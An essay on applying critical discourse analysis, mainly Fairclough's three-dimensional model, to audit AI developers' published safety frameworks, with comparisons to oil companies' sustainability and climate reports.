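# Critical discourse analysis as an audit of how AI developers define "safety"

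## What is critical discourse analysis, and what would it mean to audit a company with it?

Critical discourse analysis is the study of how the wording of texts, and the way people produce and use them, express and support relations of power. Linguists developed it from the 1970s onwards and applied it mostly to newspapers, political speech and institutions such as schools and courts. Companies that build advanced AI systems now publish a lot about the dangers of their products, including policies on when a model would be too dangerous to train or release. Much of what outsiders know about these companies' precautions comes from such documents, so some researchers have begun to read them closely, using discourse analysis and related methods. Whether this can serve as an audit depends on what the method does and what an audit requires.

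### Discourse, and what "critical" adds

In linguistics, discourse means text or talk, usually longer than a sentence, taken together with the situation in which people produce and receive it. Wodak and Meyer (2001), in *Methods of Critical Discourse Analysis*, report the linguist Theo van Leeuwen's distinction between two senses of the word. In the first sense, discourse is something people do to or with each other, such as making a promise. In the second, it is a way of representing the world, a body of talk that settles what counts as a risk or who counts as an expert. A company's safety policy is discourse in both senses, because the company uses it to make promises to the public and to describe which dangers matter and who should manage them.

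For example, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research group that evaluates AI models, quotes OpenAI's promise not to deploy models above a "High" level of capability "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". OpenAI names itself as the party that will hold back the model, but doesn't name who will minimise the risks or judge when they are small enough. Linguists call wording that leaves out who acts agent deletion. The analyst has to read the whole document before drawing conclusions from the omission, because a company may name the responsible people elsewhere. OpenAI, for instance, assigns the review of its threat models to an internal Safety Advisory Group.

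The approach began as a reaction to the linguistics of the 1970s. Many linguists, following Noam Chomsky, studied the formal rules a speaker knows, separately from how people use language in particular situations. Those who did study language in society mostly described variation and paid limited attention to hierarchy. At the University of East Anglia, Roger Fowler, Gunther Kress and their colleagues developed an alternative, which they named critical linguistics. They drew on Michael Halliday's grammar, which related grammatical forms to the social and personal needs that language serves. On this view, a writer who uses a passive verb or an abstract noun has chosen it over other ways of describing the same event, and the pattern of such choices can favour one party.

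During the 1980s, Teun van Dijk studied prejudice in news and conversation, Ruth Wodak studied talk inside institutions, and Norman Fairclough set out the social theory in *Language and Power* (1989). Fairclough later combined the analysis of a text, its production and use, and its social setting in a single model. In January 1991 the three met Kress and van Leeuwen for two days in Amsterdam, and Wodak dates the field's institutional beginning to that meeting.

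Critical discourse analysts share a research agenda more than a theory. Van Dijk (2015), in *Critical Discourse Analysis*, says it is a misunderstanding to think they have one special method. They may use any technique from the study of discourse, from grammar to ethnography, provided they ask how text and talk reproduce or resist social dominance. This freedom is a problem for auditing because two people can both carry out a critical discourse analysis of the same policy and follow quite different steps, so a reader cannot tell from the label alone what either of them did.

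For Wodak and Meyer, being "critical" means keeping distance from the data, attending to its social setting, stating one's political position openly, and reflecting on one's own role as a researcher. Practitioners also want their results to be useful, and have written expert opinions and run seminars for doctors and civil servants. Van Dijk describes the political aim as understanding, exposing and ultimately challenging social inequality, and analysts often side with those who suffer from it. Critics call such analysts biased. Wodak and Meyer list that accusation among the questions the field had not yet adequately discussed, along with how to justify one reading of a text over another.

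Van Dijk defines a group's power as the extent to which it can control what other groups do and think. One way to gain that control is to control influential kinds of public text. An AI developer has a great deal of control over its own safety policy, because its staff decide when to publish it, which dangers it covers and how to define them. According to METR's December 2025 tabulation, Meta's policy covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while Google DeepMind's also covered the manipulation of people and misalignment, which is roughly the danger that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend.

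Van Dijk calls control over readers' minds "manipulation" only when it serves the writer and goes against the readers' interests, so control of this kind is not in itself abuse. Somebody has to write a company's policy, and a critic who calls the result manipulative should explain what readers needed and did not get.

### Content analysis

Content analysis is an older technique in which the researcher sorts passages into categories and counts how many fall into each. In 1743 the Swedish state church used a version of it to check ninety hymns by unsanctioned writers for blasphemy, and found no significant difference from the approved ones. *Researching Documents and Texts*, an Oxford University Press textbook companion, says content analysis answers the questions "how many" and "how often". It describes content analysis as usually objective and discourse analysis as interpretive and subjective.

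Researchers have tried both approaches on writing about AI. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) collected OpenAI's public documents, separated those for a general audience from those for academics, and analyzed them with hand coding and software that models topics and measures changes over time. They found that discussion of safety and risk dominates the documents, without the frameworks or vocabulary of academic and advocacy ethics. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) is a critical discourse analysis of just two essays on artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people across most tasks). It compares their argumentative structure, their treatment of risk and uncertainty, and the stories they tell about the future. It explains how the essays work as rhetoric and expressly makes no claim about whether they persuaded readers.

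Textbooks separate objective counting from subjective reading too neatly, because counting can also require judgment. *Content Analysis* (2019), a methods guide, includes both implied meaning and what a text leaves unsaid in the technique's scope, and nobody can count an omission without first deciding what should have been there. The most detailed count of AI companies' policies so far, Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026), involves the same difficulty. Zhu traced 710 commitments across successive versions of these policies and checked whether the company's own account of each revision identified each material change. Across eight revisions that came with an account, 64% of material changes failed the stricter form of that test.

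Such a figure depends on someone deciding whether a line in a changelog "announces" a given change, partly announces it or doesn't mention it. When two other AI models recoded a sample, they matched Zhu's codes for this decision about 76% of the time. But the count comes with a written rule for each decision and a public sheet of every coded row, so a company can point to the row it disputes. A discourse analyst can also write down rules and publish every coded row, though the method doesn't require either.

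### The parts of an audit

An audit needs a standard to judge by, evidence, a judge who is independent of the party being audited, and a finding which that party can contest. In a financial audit, these are the accounting rules, the books, an outside accountant and a signed opinion.

On its own, critical discourse analysis mainly supplies one kind of evidence for an audit. A careful reading can establish what a company has committed itself to do, how firmly, and which responsibilities it has assigned to no one, but not what the company did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) addresses third-party assessment of companies' safety and security practices, which involves more than reading what the companies publish. Even graders who work largely from public documents can need more information. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute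 had seven experts grade nine AI companies, added a questionnaire to cover matters the companies had not disclosed. Five of the nine answered it.

The method has its own criterion, the abuse of power, but this is too broad to help an auditor decide whether a company has set its danger level for biological weapons too high. The auditor needs a more specific standard, and the company's own commitments are the natural candidate because the company has already accepted them. But a company that promises little will pass easily, and vague promises are hard to test. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found current policies so loosely worded that readers struggle to determine whether companies have kept their commitments.

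A company can also change the standard it is audited against. Microsoft promised in its 2025 policy to discuss every six months how the policy might need to improve. In the 2026 version, it changed this to at least every twelve months, which it explained as alignment with regulatory obligations. An auditor who had only the 2026 version would pass a company that would fail under the 2025 version. Zhu makes the general point that anyone working from the current version alone takes every unannounced change as the new baseline.

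Critical discourse analysis only partly meets an audit's need for independence. Discourse analysts usually have no stake in the companies they study, which makes them more independent than any internal reviewer. But they start from a declared political position, and a company may fairly ask whether any wording would have satisfied them. An auditor can answer that objection by fixing the questions and texts in advance and stating what a favourable result would look like.

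The remaining requirement, that a finding be open to challenge, is in tension with a view some leading practitioners hold. The overview *What is Critical Discourse Analysis?* reports, citing Fairclough and Wodak, that readers differ in background, knowledge and power, and so "the right interpretation does not exist". If this applied to every question about a policy, a company could neither refute a finding nor be bound by it. But a company can show that an analyst is wrong on many narrower questions, such as whether a promise names a decision-maker or whether "will" became "may" between two versions.

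### The documents

The main text to audit is a developer's safety framework, its published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Regulators, auditors and the public consult these texts to learn what a developer has promised. The frameworks began in 2023 as voluntary statements and have since gained legal weight. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must maintain one and send each update to the EU's AI Office.

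A system card accompanies the release of a particular model and reports the developer's tests and their results. Its readers are mostly researchers, journalists and business customers. The California law requires a transparency report with each new frontier model, and developers may use a system card for that purpose. Zhu left system cards out of the count because they describe what a company did at one moment, whereas a framework is a standing commitment. An auditor can usefully compare a company's commitments in its framework with the actions reported in its system cards, but should bear in mind that the company wrote both. A risk report, which usually has a broader scope than a system card, assesses the risks a developer's models pose and describes the safeguards in place.

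Blog posts are the least formal of these documents and reach the most general audience. They matter to an audit because companies often explain policy changes only there. Zhu identified 19 revisions between labelled framework versions. Four came with only a prose account, typically an announcement post, and four came with no account at all.

Policy submissions are comments that companies send to legislators and agencies to try to shape rules. They are not binding, but they show how a company describes a danger when regulation is at stake. The Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their public-policy positions with their stated safety commitments.

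Securities filings carry more legal force. US-listed companies file an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and face liability for misleading investors. The risks they list there are mainly risks to the business. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined how closely these disclosures match society's concerns, using 444 sentences about AI risk from the filings of the ten largest US technology firms and two random samples of 20 companies.

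### Who has published a framework, and what the frameworks share

Twelve developers have published a safety framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. The number more than doubled during 2025, according to MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025). Zhu's collection of September 2026 still covers twelve developers. It holds 43 framework texts, including nine that a company replaced without changing the version label.

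Most of the growth followed the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where 16 companies agreed to publish such policies; four more joined later. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed that six of those 20 had published nothing, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), and that two, IBM and Samsung, had published documents of a different kind. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and urged Mistral to produce a full one. A study of frameworks therefore covers mostly American companies and leaves out several of the developers whose precautions the public knows least about.

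METR compared the twelve in December 2025 and counted how many contained each of nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks containing it |
|---|---|
| Measures to limit misuse of deployed models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights (the files that make up a trained model) | 11 |
| Capability thresholds that call for new safeguards | 9 |
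| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Stated timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing designed to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

The dangers that recur most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) still relied on METR's counts in July 2026, but those counts are dated because six of the twelve developers revised their frameworks between METR's comparison and that month. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic's framework went from version 2.2 to version 3.4. The two rows on halting are probably the least reliable now, since the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

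A count of this sort also shows only whether a company includes a commitment, not how strong that commitment is. Amazon and xAI both appear in the row for capability thresholds. Amazon wrote that when a model crosses one, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards", while xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". "Will" and "may" differ in modality, the degree of obligation or certainty a sentence expresses. A discourse analyst would start with that difference, then ask who decides what is "appropriate". Microsoft has said it leaves some things loose because qualitative thresholds "offer important flexibility" while the understanding of how to assess these risks is still developing. An analyst who reads vague wording as self-protection has to address that explanation, and both may be true of the same sentence.

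## How does Fairclough's three-dimensional model work?

Moving from a difference in wording, such as Amazon's "will" and xAI's "may", to a claim about power takes several steps. Norman Fairclough's model is the best-known attempt to set them out. *Critical discourse analysis and the marketization of public discourse* (Fairclough, 1993) treats every instance of language use as three things at once: a written or spoken text, an instance of discursive practice (the ways people produce, distribute and read texts), and a piece of social practice, something people do within institutions and relations of power.

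Fairclough (1995), in the essay collection *Critical Discourse Analysis*, gives the analyst a task for each dimension. The analyst describes the language of the text, interprets how the text relates to the processes of writing and reading it, and explains how those processes relate to society. In this model, text and society connect only through writing and reading. Social conditions affect how people write, which leaves traces in the wording, and readers use the wording as cues to the text's meaning.

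Analysts often skip the middle step, going straight from a passive verb to the interests of big business without showing how those interests shaped the wording. Christopher Candlin, who edited the series in which the collection appeared, complains in the preface that much critical analysis separates written texts from the conditions in which people produced and received them, looks at the language superficially, and then leaps to conclusions about society.

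### Describing the text

Fairclough borrows from Halliday's grammar the idea that a writer uses any clause to represent some part of the world, take up a relation to the reader, and connect to the surrounding clauses. Vocabulary, metaphor and the choice of who acts mainly affect how the writer represents the world, while modality mainly affects the writer's relation to the reader.

The analyst examines vocabulary by asking which words the writer chose over the alternatives and which sense of a word stands out. Fairclough traced the word "enterprise" through the speeches of a minister in Margaret Thatcher's government and argued that a speaker can change which of a word's meanings stands out by changing what surrounds it. The analyst also checks whether the document gives a standard for words of approval such as "appropriate" or "robust".

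Next, the analyst goes through the verbs and asks who does what to whom. To find agent deletion, the analyst puts "by whom?" after each passive verb and looks for an answer nearby. To find a nominalisation, the analyst turns the noun back into a verb. "Mitigation of risks" becomes "somebody reduces the risks", which makes it obvious that the writer hasn't said who reduces them, when or by how much. Both forms have legitimate uses. The writer may not know who the agent is, and technical prose can hardly do without nouns for procedures. Billig objects in *The Language of Critical Discourse Analysis* that critical analysts tend to use nominalisations even while criticising them.

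To study modality, the analyst marks modal verbs, adverbs such as "probably" and phrases such as "aim to", then replaces each with a stronger or weaker form to see what changes. "Will" needs particular care because English speakers use it both to promise and to predict.

A presupposition is something a writer takes for granted without asserting it. Fairclough discusses a standard example, "The Soviet threat cost the West dear". The writer doesn't claim that there was a Soviet threat, but the word "the" leads the reader to assume one. The usual test is to negate the sentence. "The Soviet threat did not cost the West dear" still assumes a threat, so the threat is presupposed. Readers are less likely to dispute a point that the writer hasn't openly made. Presuppositions are important to the later stages of the analysis because Fairclough holds that ideologies are generally implicit assumptions.

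Analysing a metaphor means identifying the field a word is borrowed from and the associations it brings. On 24 May 1985, British newspapers reported on a call by members of Parliament for tougher action against hard drugs. *The Guardian*'s headline, as listed in Fairclough's collection, was "MPs urge harsher heroin penalties", while *The Sun*'s was "Call up forces in drug battle". *The Sun* borrows its words from war, which implies soldiers and an enemy, whereas penalties are a matter for courts and legislators. Its headline also omits the MPs, so their recommendation becomes a demand with no stated source.

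Omissions can matter as much as any of these features. Fairclough's example is whether reports on the Gulf War included civilian casualties. A meaningful omission is harder to establish than a passive verb, because every text leaves out nearly everything that it could mention. The best evidence comes from comparing similar texts, because if another writer included a topic, it was available.

Fairclough applied the whole model to a consultation between a British family doctor and an alcoholic patient. In the transcript, the doctor asks whether the patient has started drinking again. This is presumably the vital medical question, but the doctor asks it so quietly and quickly that it sounds like an aside. At the end, the doctor tells the patient to keep coming back, but hedges several times and adds "if that's possible". The doctor runs the conversation while seeming to give up control of it.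 All of this is description, which a second analyst could check against the recording.

### Interpreting the discursive practice

The analyst now asks who wrote the text, who could change it before publication, and which earlier texts and familiar forms the writers drew on. The analyst also asks where the text went next and how its readers interpreted it.

Some of the answers are visible in the text. A writer may quote or echo another document, which is intertextuality in the narrow sense. A writer may also mix whole genres, Fairclough's term for ways of using language that go with a recognised activity, such as a job interview or a scientific paper. Fairclough calls this mixing interdiscursivity. The doctor's manner makes sense as a mixture of the traditional consultation, in which doctors ask the questions and set the agenda, and counselling, in which the counsellor appears to let the client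 lead. In a corporate policy, one paragraph may read like a contract and the next like an advertisement, and an analyst should be slow to hold the company to the second in the same way as the first.

Distribution matters because people change texts as they pass them on. Reporters and editors, following their own routines, turned the MPs' report into *The Sun*'s headline, and an analyst who had only the headline would misunderstand what the MPs had said. Fairclough calls a sequence of texts like this a chain. A safety policy is also part of a chain, which runs from internal drafts to the published document, the announcement, the news story and perhaps a regulator's file.

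In practice, the model is weakest on how people read texts. Fairclough admits that the papers in the 1995 collection discuss how people produce texts but rarely how they consume them. He also accepts the criticism, familiar in media studies, that analysts cannot deduce a text's ideological effects from the text alone, because readers bring different resources to it. Recent studies of writing about AI mostly respond by limiting their claims. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), which applies Fairclough's approach to texts by AI executives, does not speculate about effects on audiences because establishing them would take extensive empirical work. *The Compulsory Imaginary* also makes no claims about these effects. This is honest, but it leaves half of the model's middle dimension unexamined, and claims about how a company's language affects the public would still need audience research.

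### Explaining the social practice

At the third stage, the analyst asks which institutions the text serves, whose authority it assumes, and whether it helps maintain or change existing power relations. Fairclough asks these questions about the immediate situation, the institution and the whole society. For instance, a remark between husband and wife can be part of their own relationship, of the family as an institution, and of relations between men and women generally.

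Two concepts are central here. The first is ideology, by which Fairclough means ways of representing the world that help to reproduce relations of domination. Calling an assumption ideological in this sense is mainly a claim about its effect, rather than a claim that it is false. Fairclough adds that critics need methods beyond discourse analysis to judge whether a proposition is true or well grounded. An auditor who wants to know whether a company's tests would detect a dangerous model therefore has to consult people who understand the tests.

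The other concept is hegemony, which Fairclough takes from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci. It refers to leadership that a dominant class secures by winning consent, with coercion in reserve. This consent is partial and unstable, so the dominant class has to keep renewing it, and others can contest it. People win and lose consent largely through discourse, and they also struggle for control over which ways of talking and writing are accepted.

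Fairclough explains the doctor's mixed manner using facts that are not in the transcript. The doctor belonged to a minority within official medicine that was open to alternative medicine and counselling, and colleagues who knew this might well take his informality as a stand against medical authority. But many kinds of institutions were adopting a conversational style at the time, and some trained their staff in it for commercial reasons. Fairclough ends by suspecting that the mixture is at least ambivalent, since it may be democratic or may be a new way of controlling the patient. He could not settle that question even with a recording and inside knowledge of the profession, so an analyst with only a published document should expect many explanations to stay open.

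A study shorter than a book can cover all three stages. *Judging Data* (2025), which examines how Chinese courts came to treat data as property, combines them in a single plan. At the level of text, it analyzes terms and modality, including the use of "may" and "should", in judgments and official interpretations. For discursive practice, it traces how the Supreme People's Court and the high court of Zhejiang province write and circulate these documents. For social practice, it considers them in light of the demand for uniform rules across a national market and the risk of strengthening platform monopolies.

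### Two invented sentences

Neither of the following sentences comes from a real document. Both are inventions for the purpose of illustration.

- The safeguards sentence: "Appropriate safeguards will be implemented where risks are identified."
- The release sentence: "We will not release the model until it passes the tests in section 3."

The safeguards sentence has two passive verbs with no stated agent, so a reader cannot tell who implements the safeguards or who identifies the risks. It gives no standard for "appropriate". Because the duty depends on somebody finding a risk, a risk that nobody looks for creates no duty. The sentence also doesn't specify an order of events, so the company could release the model first and add the safeguards later without contradicting it.

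In the release sentence, "we" identifies the company, and outsiders can normally observe whether a model has been released. "Until" puts the test before the release. But this wording also has gaps. "Tests" turns an action into a noun, and the model is the subject of "passes", so the sentence doesn't mention the people who run the tests and decide the result. The phrase "the tests in section 3" presupposes that section 3 contains some. "Passes" is a metaphor from examinations and implies a pass mark fixed beforehand, which section 3 may or may not contain. "Until" also suggests, without asserting it, that the model will eventually pass.

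Counting modal verbs would give the two sentences the same score, since each has one "will". But "we will" normally makes a promise, while "safeguards will be implemented" can also be read as a forecast. So on the wording alone, the release sentence is the firmer commitment, and an outsider can say what would break it. This doesn't mean the company behind it is more careful, because the tests might be trivial, and the document containing the safeguards sentence might set out strict rules, with names and dates, two pages later.

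Interpretation begins with that possibility. The analyst reads the rest of the document, then earlier versions of it, then similar documents from other organisations. Suppose the safeguards sentence resembles the language of technical standards, where passive verbs are customary. The drafter may have copied the form without intending to hide who implements the safeguards. Or suppose an earlier draft said "the safety team will implement", and a lawyer removed the team to limit the company's liability. Both explanations fit the published sentence equally well, and the analyst would need drafts, messages or interviews to choose between them. The release sentence could also change meaning when others report it. If a newspaper writes that the company "promises not to release unsafe models", it turns a promise about certain tests into a promise about safety. The analyst should not blame the company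 for the newspaper's version unless the company's press office suggested it.

At the level of social practice, a critic might say that the safeguards sentence leaves every decision with the company, which helps make it seem normal that developers judge their own risks. The same is true of the release sentence, because the company presumably wrote section 3 too. On Gramsci's account, the release sentence might even do more to secure the company's authority, since people consent more readily to a power that visibly restrains itself. This is an insight into self-regulation, but if a vague promise and a firm one both support the same explanation, the wording cannot test that explanation. The analyst has to look instead at what the law requires, whether any outside body could block a release, which alternatives people proposed and who rejected them, and whether the same assumption recurs in many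 companies' texts.

| Conclusion | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|
| The safeguards sentence names nobody who must act | The sentence |
| The policy as a whole names nobody | The rest of the document |
| The company has weakened an earlier promise | Previous versions |
| A lawyer removed the name to limit liability | Drafts, messages or interviews |
| The tests in section 3 are demanding | The test design, with expert judgment |
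| Readers come away reassured | Surveys or interviews with readers |
| The company kept the promise in the release sentence | Test records and the release date |
| Such wording helps companies avoid outside control | Many texts, together with legal and political history |

An analyst can draw the conclusions in the first three rows from published text alone. A company could also refute these conclusions most easily if the analyst had made a mistake.

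### What changed in the later version

In *CDA as Dialectical Reasoning*, Fairclough counts three main versions of his approach and says that they changed largely in response to changes in society. The 1989 version criticised ideology's part in reproducing the existing order. The 1992 version dealt with discourse as part of social change, especially attempts to impose market reforms from above. After the financial crisis that began in 2007, Fairclough turned to deliberation, or arguments about what to do.

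*Analysing Discourse* (Fairclough, 2003) falls between the second and third of these and belongs to the dialectical-relational approach. In this approach, discourse is one element of a social practice, alongside others such as activities, objects, beliefs and institutions. "Dialectical" means that the elements differ but shape and partly absorb one another. For example, a company's rule for releasing models can exist as wording in a policy, a habit among staff and a permission in software. A change in the wording may or may not carry over to the habit and the software.

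Fairclough writes in *The Dialectics of Discourse* that analysts cannot take the role of discourse in a practice for granted, and that it may be more important in one practice than in another. An auditor therefore has to find out how much language matters in the practice under study. For example, a team might decide whether to release a model by looking at test scores, a budget and a competitor's launch date, without reading the policy at all.

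The later version also sorts the uses of discourse differently: people use language to act, to represent the world, and to present themselves as a certain kind of person or organisation. Fairclough calls the settled ways of doing these things genres, discourses and styles, respectively. With the release sentence, a company makes a promise, represents release as the moment danger begins, and presents itself as cautious. The representation of release is easy to overlook. A model can do damage inside the company before release, and a reader who accepts release as the decisive moment may never ask about that.

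*Persuasive language of responsible organisation?* (Nwagbara and Belal, 2019) examines the social responsibility reports of six oil companies in Nigeria. It describes Fairclough's approach as a model with three levels: words and texts, organisational actions, and social conditions. At the middle level, it uses linguistic choices as a proxy for the organisation's discourse. This is reasonable for studying what image a company builds of itself, as the paper does. But an auditor wants to know whether an organisation's actions match its words, and using this proxy would assume the answer.

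### Jäger and Maier's procedure

*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026), the main study of AI companies' safety language, uses a different procedure, taken from *Analysing discourses and dispositives* (Jäger and Maier, 2014). Jäger and Maier build on the philosopher Michel Foucault and ask what counts as valid knowledge at a certain time and place. Fairclough usually begins with a particular text or conversation, whereas they begin with a discourse strand, which is everything people say on one topic across many texts. They argue that the effects of a single text are almost too small to prove, and that a discourse gains its influence through constant repetition.

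Their first step, structural analysis, maps the strand. The researcher lists all the relevant articles, notes their layout, arguments and vocabulary, and sorts their subtopics into groups. For stem cell research, the groups might be its benefits, costs, legal implications and ethical problems. The researcher then counts how often each group appears, looks for subtopics that are conspicuously missing, and records where the strand overlaps with others, such as business or medicine.

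For the detailed analysis, the researcher picks out texts that are typical of the strand. Several people can rate the candidates against set criteria so that the choice doesn't rest on one person's taste. The researcher then asks a long list of questions about each chosen text, including who wrote it and on what occasion, what form the argument takes, which actors appear and how the author portrays them, and what the author assumes about human beings, society and the future. In the last step, synoptic analysis, the researcher compares the results of the other two steps and arrives at an overall account of the position from which the newspaper or organisation speaks. Researchers usually repeat the cycle several times, dropping weak interpretations, and stop when new material only repeats arguments they already have. Jäger and Maier say that this happens surprisingly soon.

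Jäger and Maier give grammar a much smaller place than Fairclough does. Linguistic concepts get "only one slot" in their toolbox, whereas Fairclough insists that no account of a text's content is satisfactory if it neglects the form. Their procedure also has no separate stage for how people write and read texts, although its questions about author and occasion partly address this. They share Fairclough's interest in power but warn against assuming that its effects reflect anyone's conscious intention to manipulate. A company's staff, for example, may repeat their industry's usual phrases simply out of habit.

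De and colleagues applied the three steps to 75 documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They built one set of structural codes for content, such as "Developer Responsibility" and "Enforcement Limitations", and then another for language strategies, such as "Cautious Innovation". Finally, they compared the patterns across both sets. They departed from the original procedure by having the first author apply the detailed codes to the whole collection, instead of choosing a few typical texts for close reading. This avoids the risk of a poor selection but leaves less time to analyse the grammar of each sentence.

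Jäger and Maier's approach suits the study of how an industry talks about safety, which depends on what many texts have in common. It suits the audit of a single policy less well, because a company's commitments can depend on one untypical clause, such as an emergency exception on the last page, and a researcher who selects for typicality is likely to miss it. Fairclough's plain description of who must do what, under which condition, and how firmly is better suited to analysing that clause.

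## What has the method shown about corporate sustainability and risk reports?

By 2017, 93% of the world's 250 largest companies were reporting on their social and environmental performance, according to a survey by the accounting firm KPMG that Nwagbara and Belal cite. Most researchers who study such reports have used content analysis, but a growing number use discourse analysis, and many of these study oil companies. Oil companies make a good test of the method because readers can compare what the companies wrote with independent records of what they did, left by courts, regulators and accident investigators.

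### Six oil companies in Nigeria

Nwagbara and Belal used Fairclough's later approach to study how oil companies in Nigeria used language to present themselves as a "responsible organisation". They collected 24 social responsibility reports for 2009 to 2012 from the Nigerian businesses of Shell, ExxonMobil, Chevron, Total and Eni, and from Oando, the largest Nigerian oil and gas company. Together the six produced more than 85% of the country's oil and gas.

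The researchers sorted the wording by length. Among single words, they looked for nouns such as "partner" and "progress", the pronouns "we" and "our", verbs such as "reach out", and adjectives such as "stable". Among phrases, they looked for statements of purpose, such as Chevron's "to further improve the RDC's effectiveness", and prepositional phrases, such as Oando's claim that sustainability is "at the heart of all we do". They divided longer constructions into appeals to ethics and statements of reasons. They read everything by hand and related the passages to three kinds of persuasion: teaching readers a new response, strengthening one they already have, and changing their minds.

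Nwagbara and Belal's most useful reading is of the verbs Chevron used to describe its work in Nigeria. In 2010 Chevron wrote that it "reaches out each day" to people in the country's cities and towns, and that its programmes help to combat disease. Nwagbara and Belal point out that people who reach out or help are doing a favour. But many people in the Niger Delta, where oil production has caused serious pollution, expect the companies to help repair the damage. Chevron's wording presents as a favour what these people might consider an obligation. This is an example of framing, or presenting a subject so that some aspects stand out more than others. A reader who accepts Chevron's framing is less likely to ask what the company owes.

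The reading of "we" is less convincing. Describing how it gets feedback from stakeholders, Oando wrote, "We employ a range of channels and mechanisms." Nwagbara and Belal read the pronoun as a way to make those stakeholders feel included. But "we" can only mean the company here, since the stakeholders are the ones giving it feedback. The pronoun also tells readers who is responsible. If an analyst treats "we" as manipulation and agent deletion as evasion, the company has no acceptable way to write the sentence.

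The paper also contains simple mistakes. Nwagbara and Belal call "reaches" a modal auxiliary, like "must" or "may", but it is an ordinary verb. They say Chevron's "RDC" is a research and development committee, although the passage they quote defines it as a Regional Development Committee, which speaks for the communities. Neither mistake affects the general conclusion that the companies portrayed themselves favourably, which few readers would have doubted anyway. But in an audit, a company could fairly demand that such mistakes be corrected.

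A bigger problem is that the researchers focused on passages that present the company as responsible, and assumed that the companies were writing to persuade. They do not report how much of the 24 reports dealt with spills, fines or complaints, or whether some companies were franker than others. Even a candid report contains some favourable sentences, so the result could have been the same whether the six companies were candid or deceitful.

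Nwagbara and Belal cite other people's investigations as evidence that the companies behaved worse than they claimed. In 2009, Amnesty International and Friends of the Earth filed a complaint accusing Shell of deliberately falsifying its social responsibility reporting. Amnesty and the United Nations Environment Programme both reported on oil pollution in the Niger Delta in 2011. A court held Shell liable for pollution in Nigeria in January 2013. Amnesty accused Shell of "manifestly false claims about oil pollution" in the title of a 2015 publication.

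This evidence is serious, but Nwagbara and Belal use it only as background and never compare a specific finding with a specific sentence. Also, the court finding and the accusations of false reporting concern Shell, so they cannot show that Oando misled anyone. Several passages in the study contain claims that somebody could have checked.

| Claim in the company's report | What would test it |
|---|---|
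| Chevron, 2012: most of the development in local communities is due to Chevron | Spending and projects by government, charities and other companies in the same places |
| Shell, 2010: it had agreements covering 244 communities | The signed agreements, and the communities' accounts of what followed |
| Eni, 2012: growth in the Human Development Index shows significant progress in the country | The index itself, and evidence that Eni's work affected it |
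| Oando, 2012: it encourages partners and contractors to hire from host communities | Hiring records |
| ExxonMobil, 2010: it will "continue to operate with the highest standards of safety" | Nothing, until the company names the standards |

Discourse analysis helps most with ExxonMobil's sentence. "Continue" presupposes that the company already meets the highest standards, but the quoted passage doesn't identify any. The sentence may still express a sincere aspiration, and some theorists think such aspirations can improve conduct. With the other claims, a careful reader can work out what information is missing, but someone then has to find it. In Chevron's case, it isn't clear who is speaking. The original passage calls Chevron "a very reliable partner" and refers to "our communities", which sounds like a local representative quoted by the company.

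### Climate reports from Total, Equinor and others

Dahl and Fløttum (2019), in *Climate change as a corporate strategy issue*, compared one climate strategy report each from Total, Suncor Energy and Statoil (now Equinor). They examined how the words "responsibility", "risk" and "opportunity" were used in their immediate context. Total presented climate change mainly as a responsibility it was ready to take on, Suncor as a business risk, and Statoil as a business opportunity. Across all the reports, risk was the most common of the three.

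All three companies were responding to pressure from investors, so the differences suggest that neither the industry nor the occasion dictated the wording. But Dahl and Fløttum used only three search terms, which could easily miss, for instance, a company describing climate change as harm caused by its own products. They recommend a broader range of words for future studies. The comparison also doesn't show which company did most to cut emissions. A company can accept responsibility in a report and change very little, so Total's talk of responsibility isn't evidence that it did more than Suncor, which talked of risk.

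In *The Paradoxes in Corporate Sustainability Communication*, Vanvik (2024) analysed Equinor's seven annual reports from 2015 to 2021. She applied Fairclough's three dimensions to the introductions, the strategy and governance chapters, and statements about the future. She found that Equinor relied heavily on nominalisation and on cautious verbs such as "believe", "intend" and "strive". It also mixed the language of sustainable development with that of markets. Vanvik concluded that this helped the company defend its legitimacy while remaining mainly an oil and gas producer.

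Some of this evidence is weak. Vanvik's main example of nominalisation is "climate change", which leaves out who is causing it. But scientists and environmental campaigners use the same term, and she notes that it goes back to the 19th century, so we can't infer anything about Equinor from its use of the term. The sentences around it are better evidence. Equinor mostly mentioned climate change as a source of risks to the company, such as new regulations and changing demand, and later as an opportunity. A reader could easily forget that the company's products contribute to the problem.

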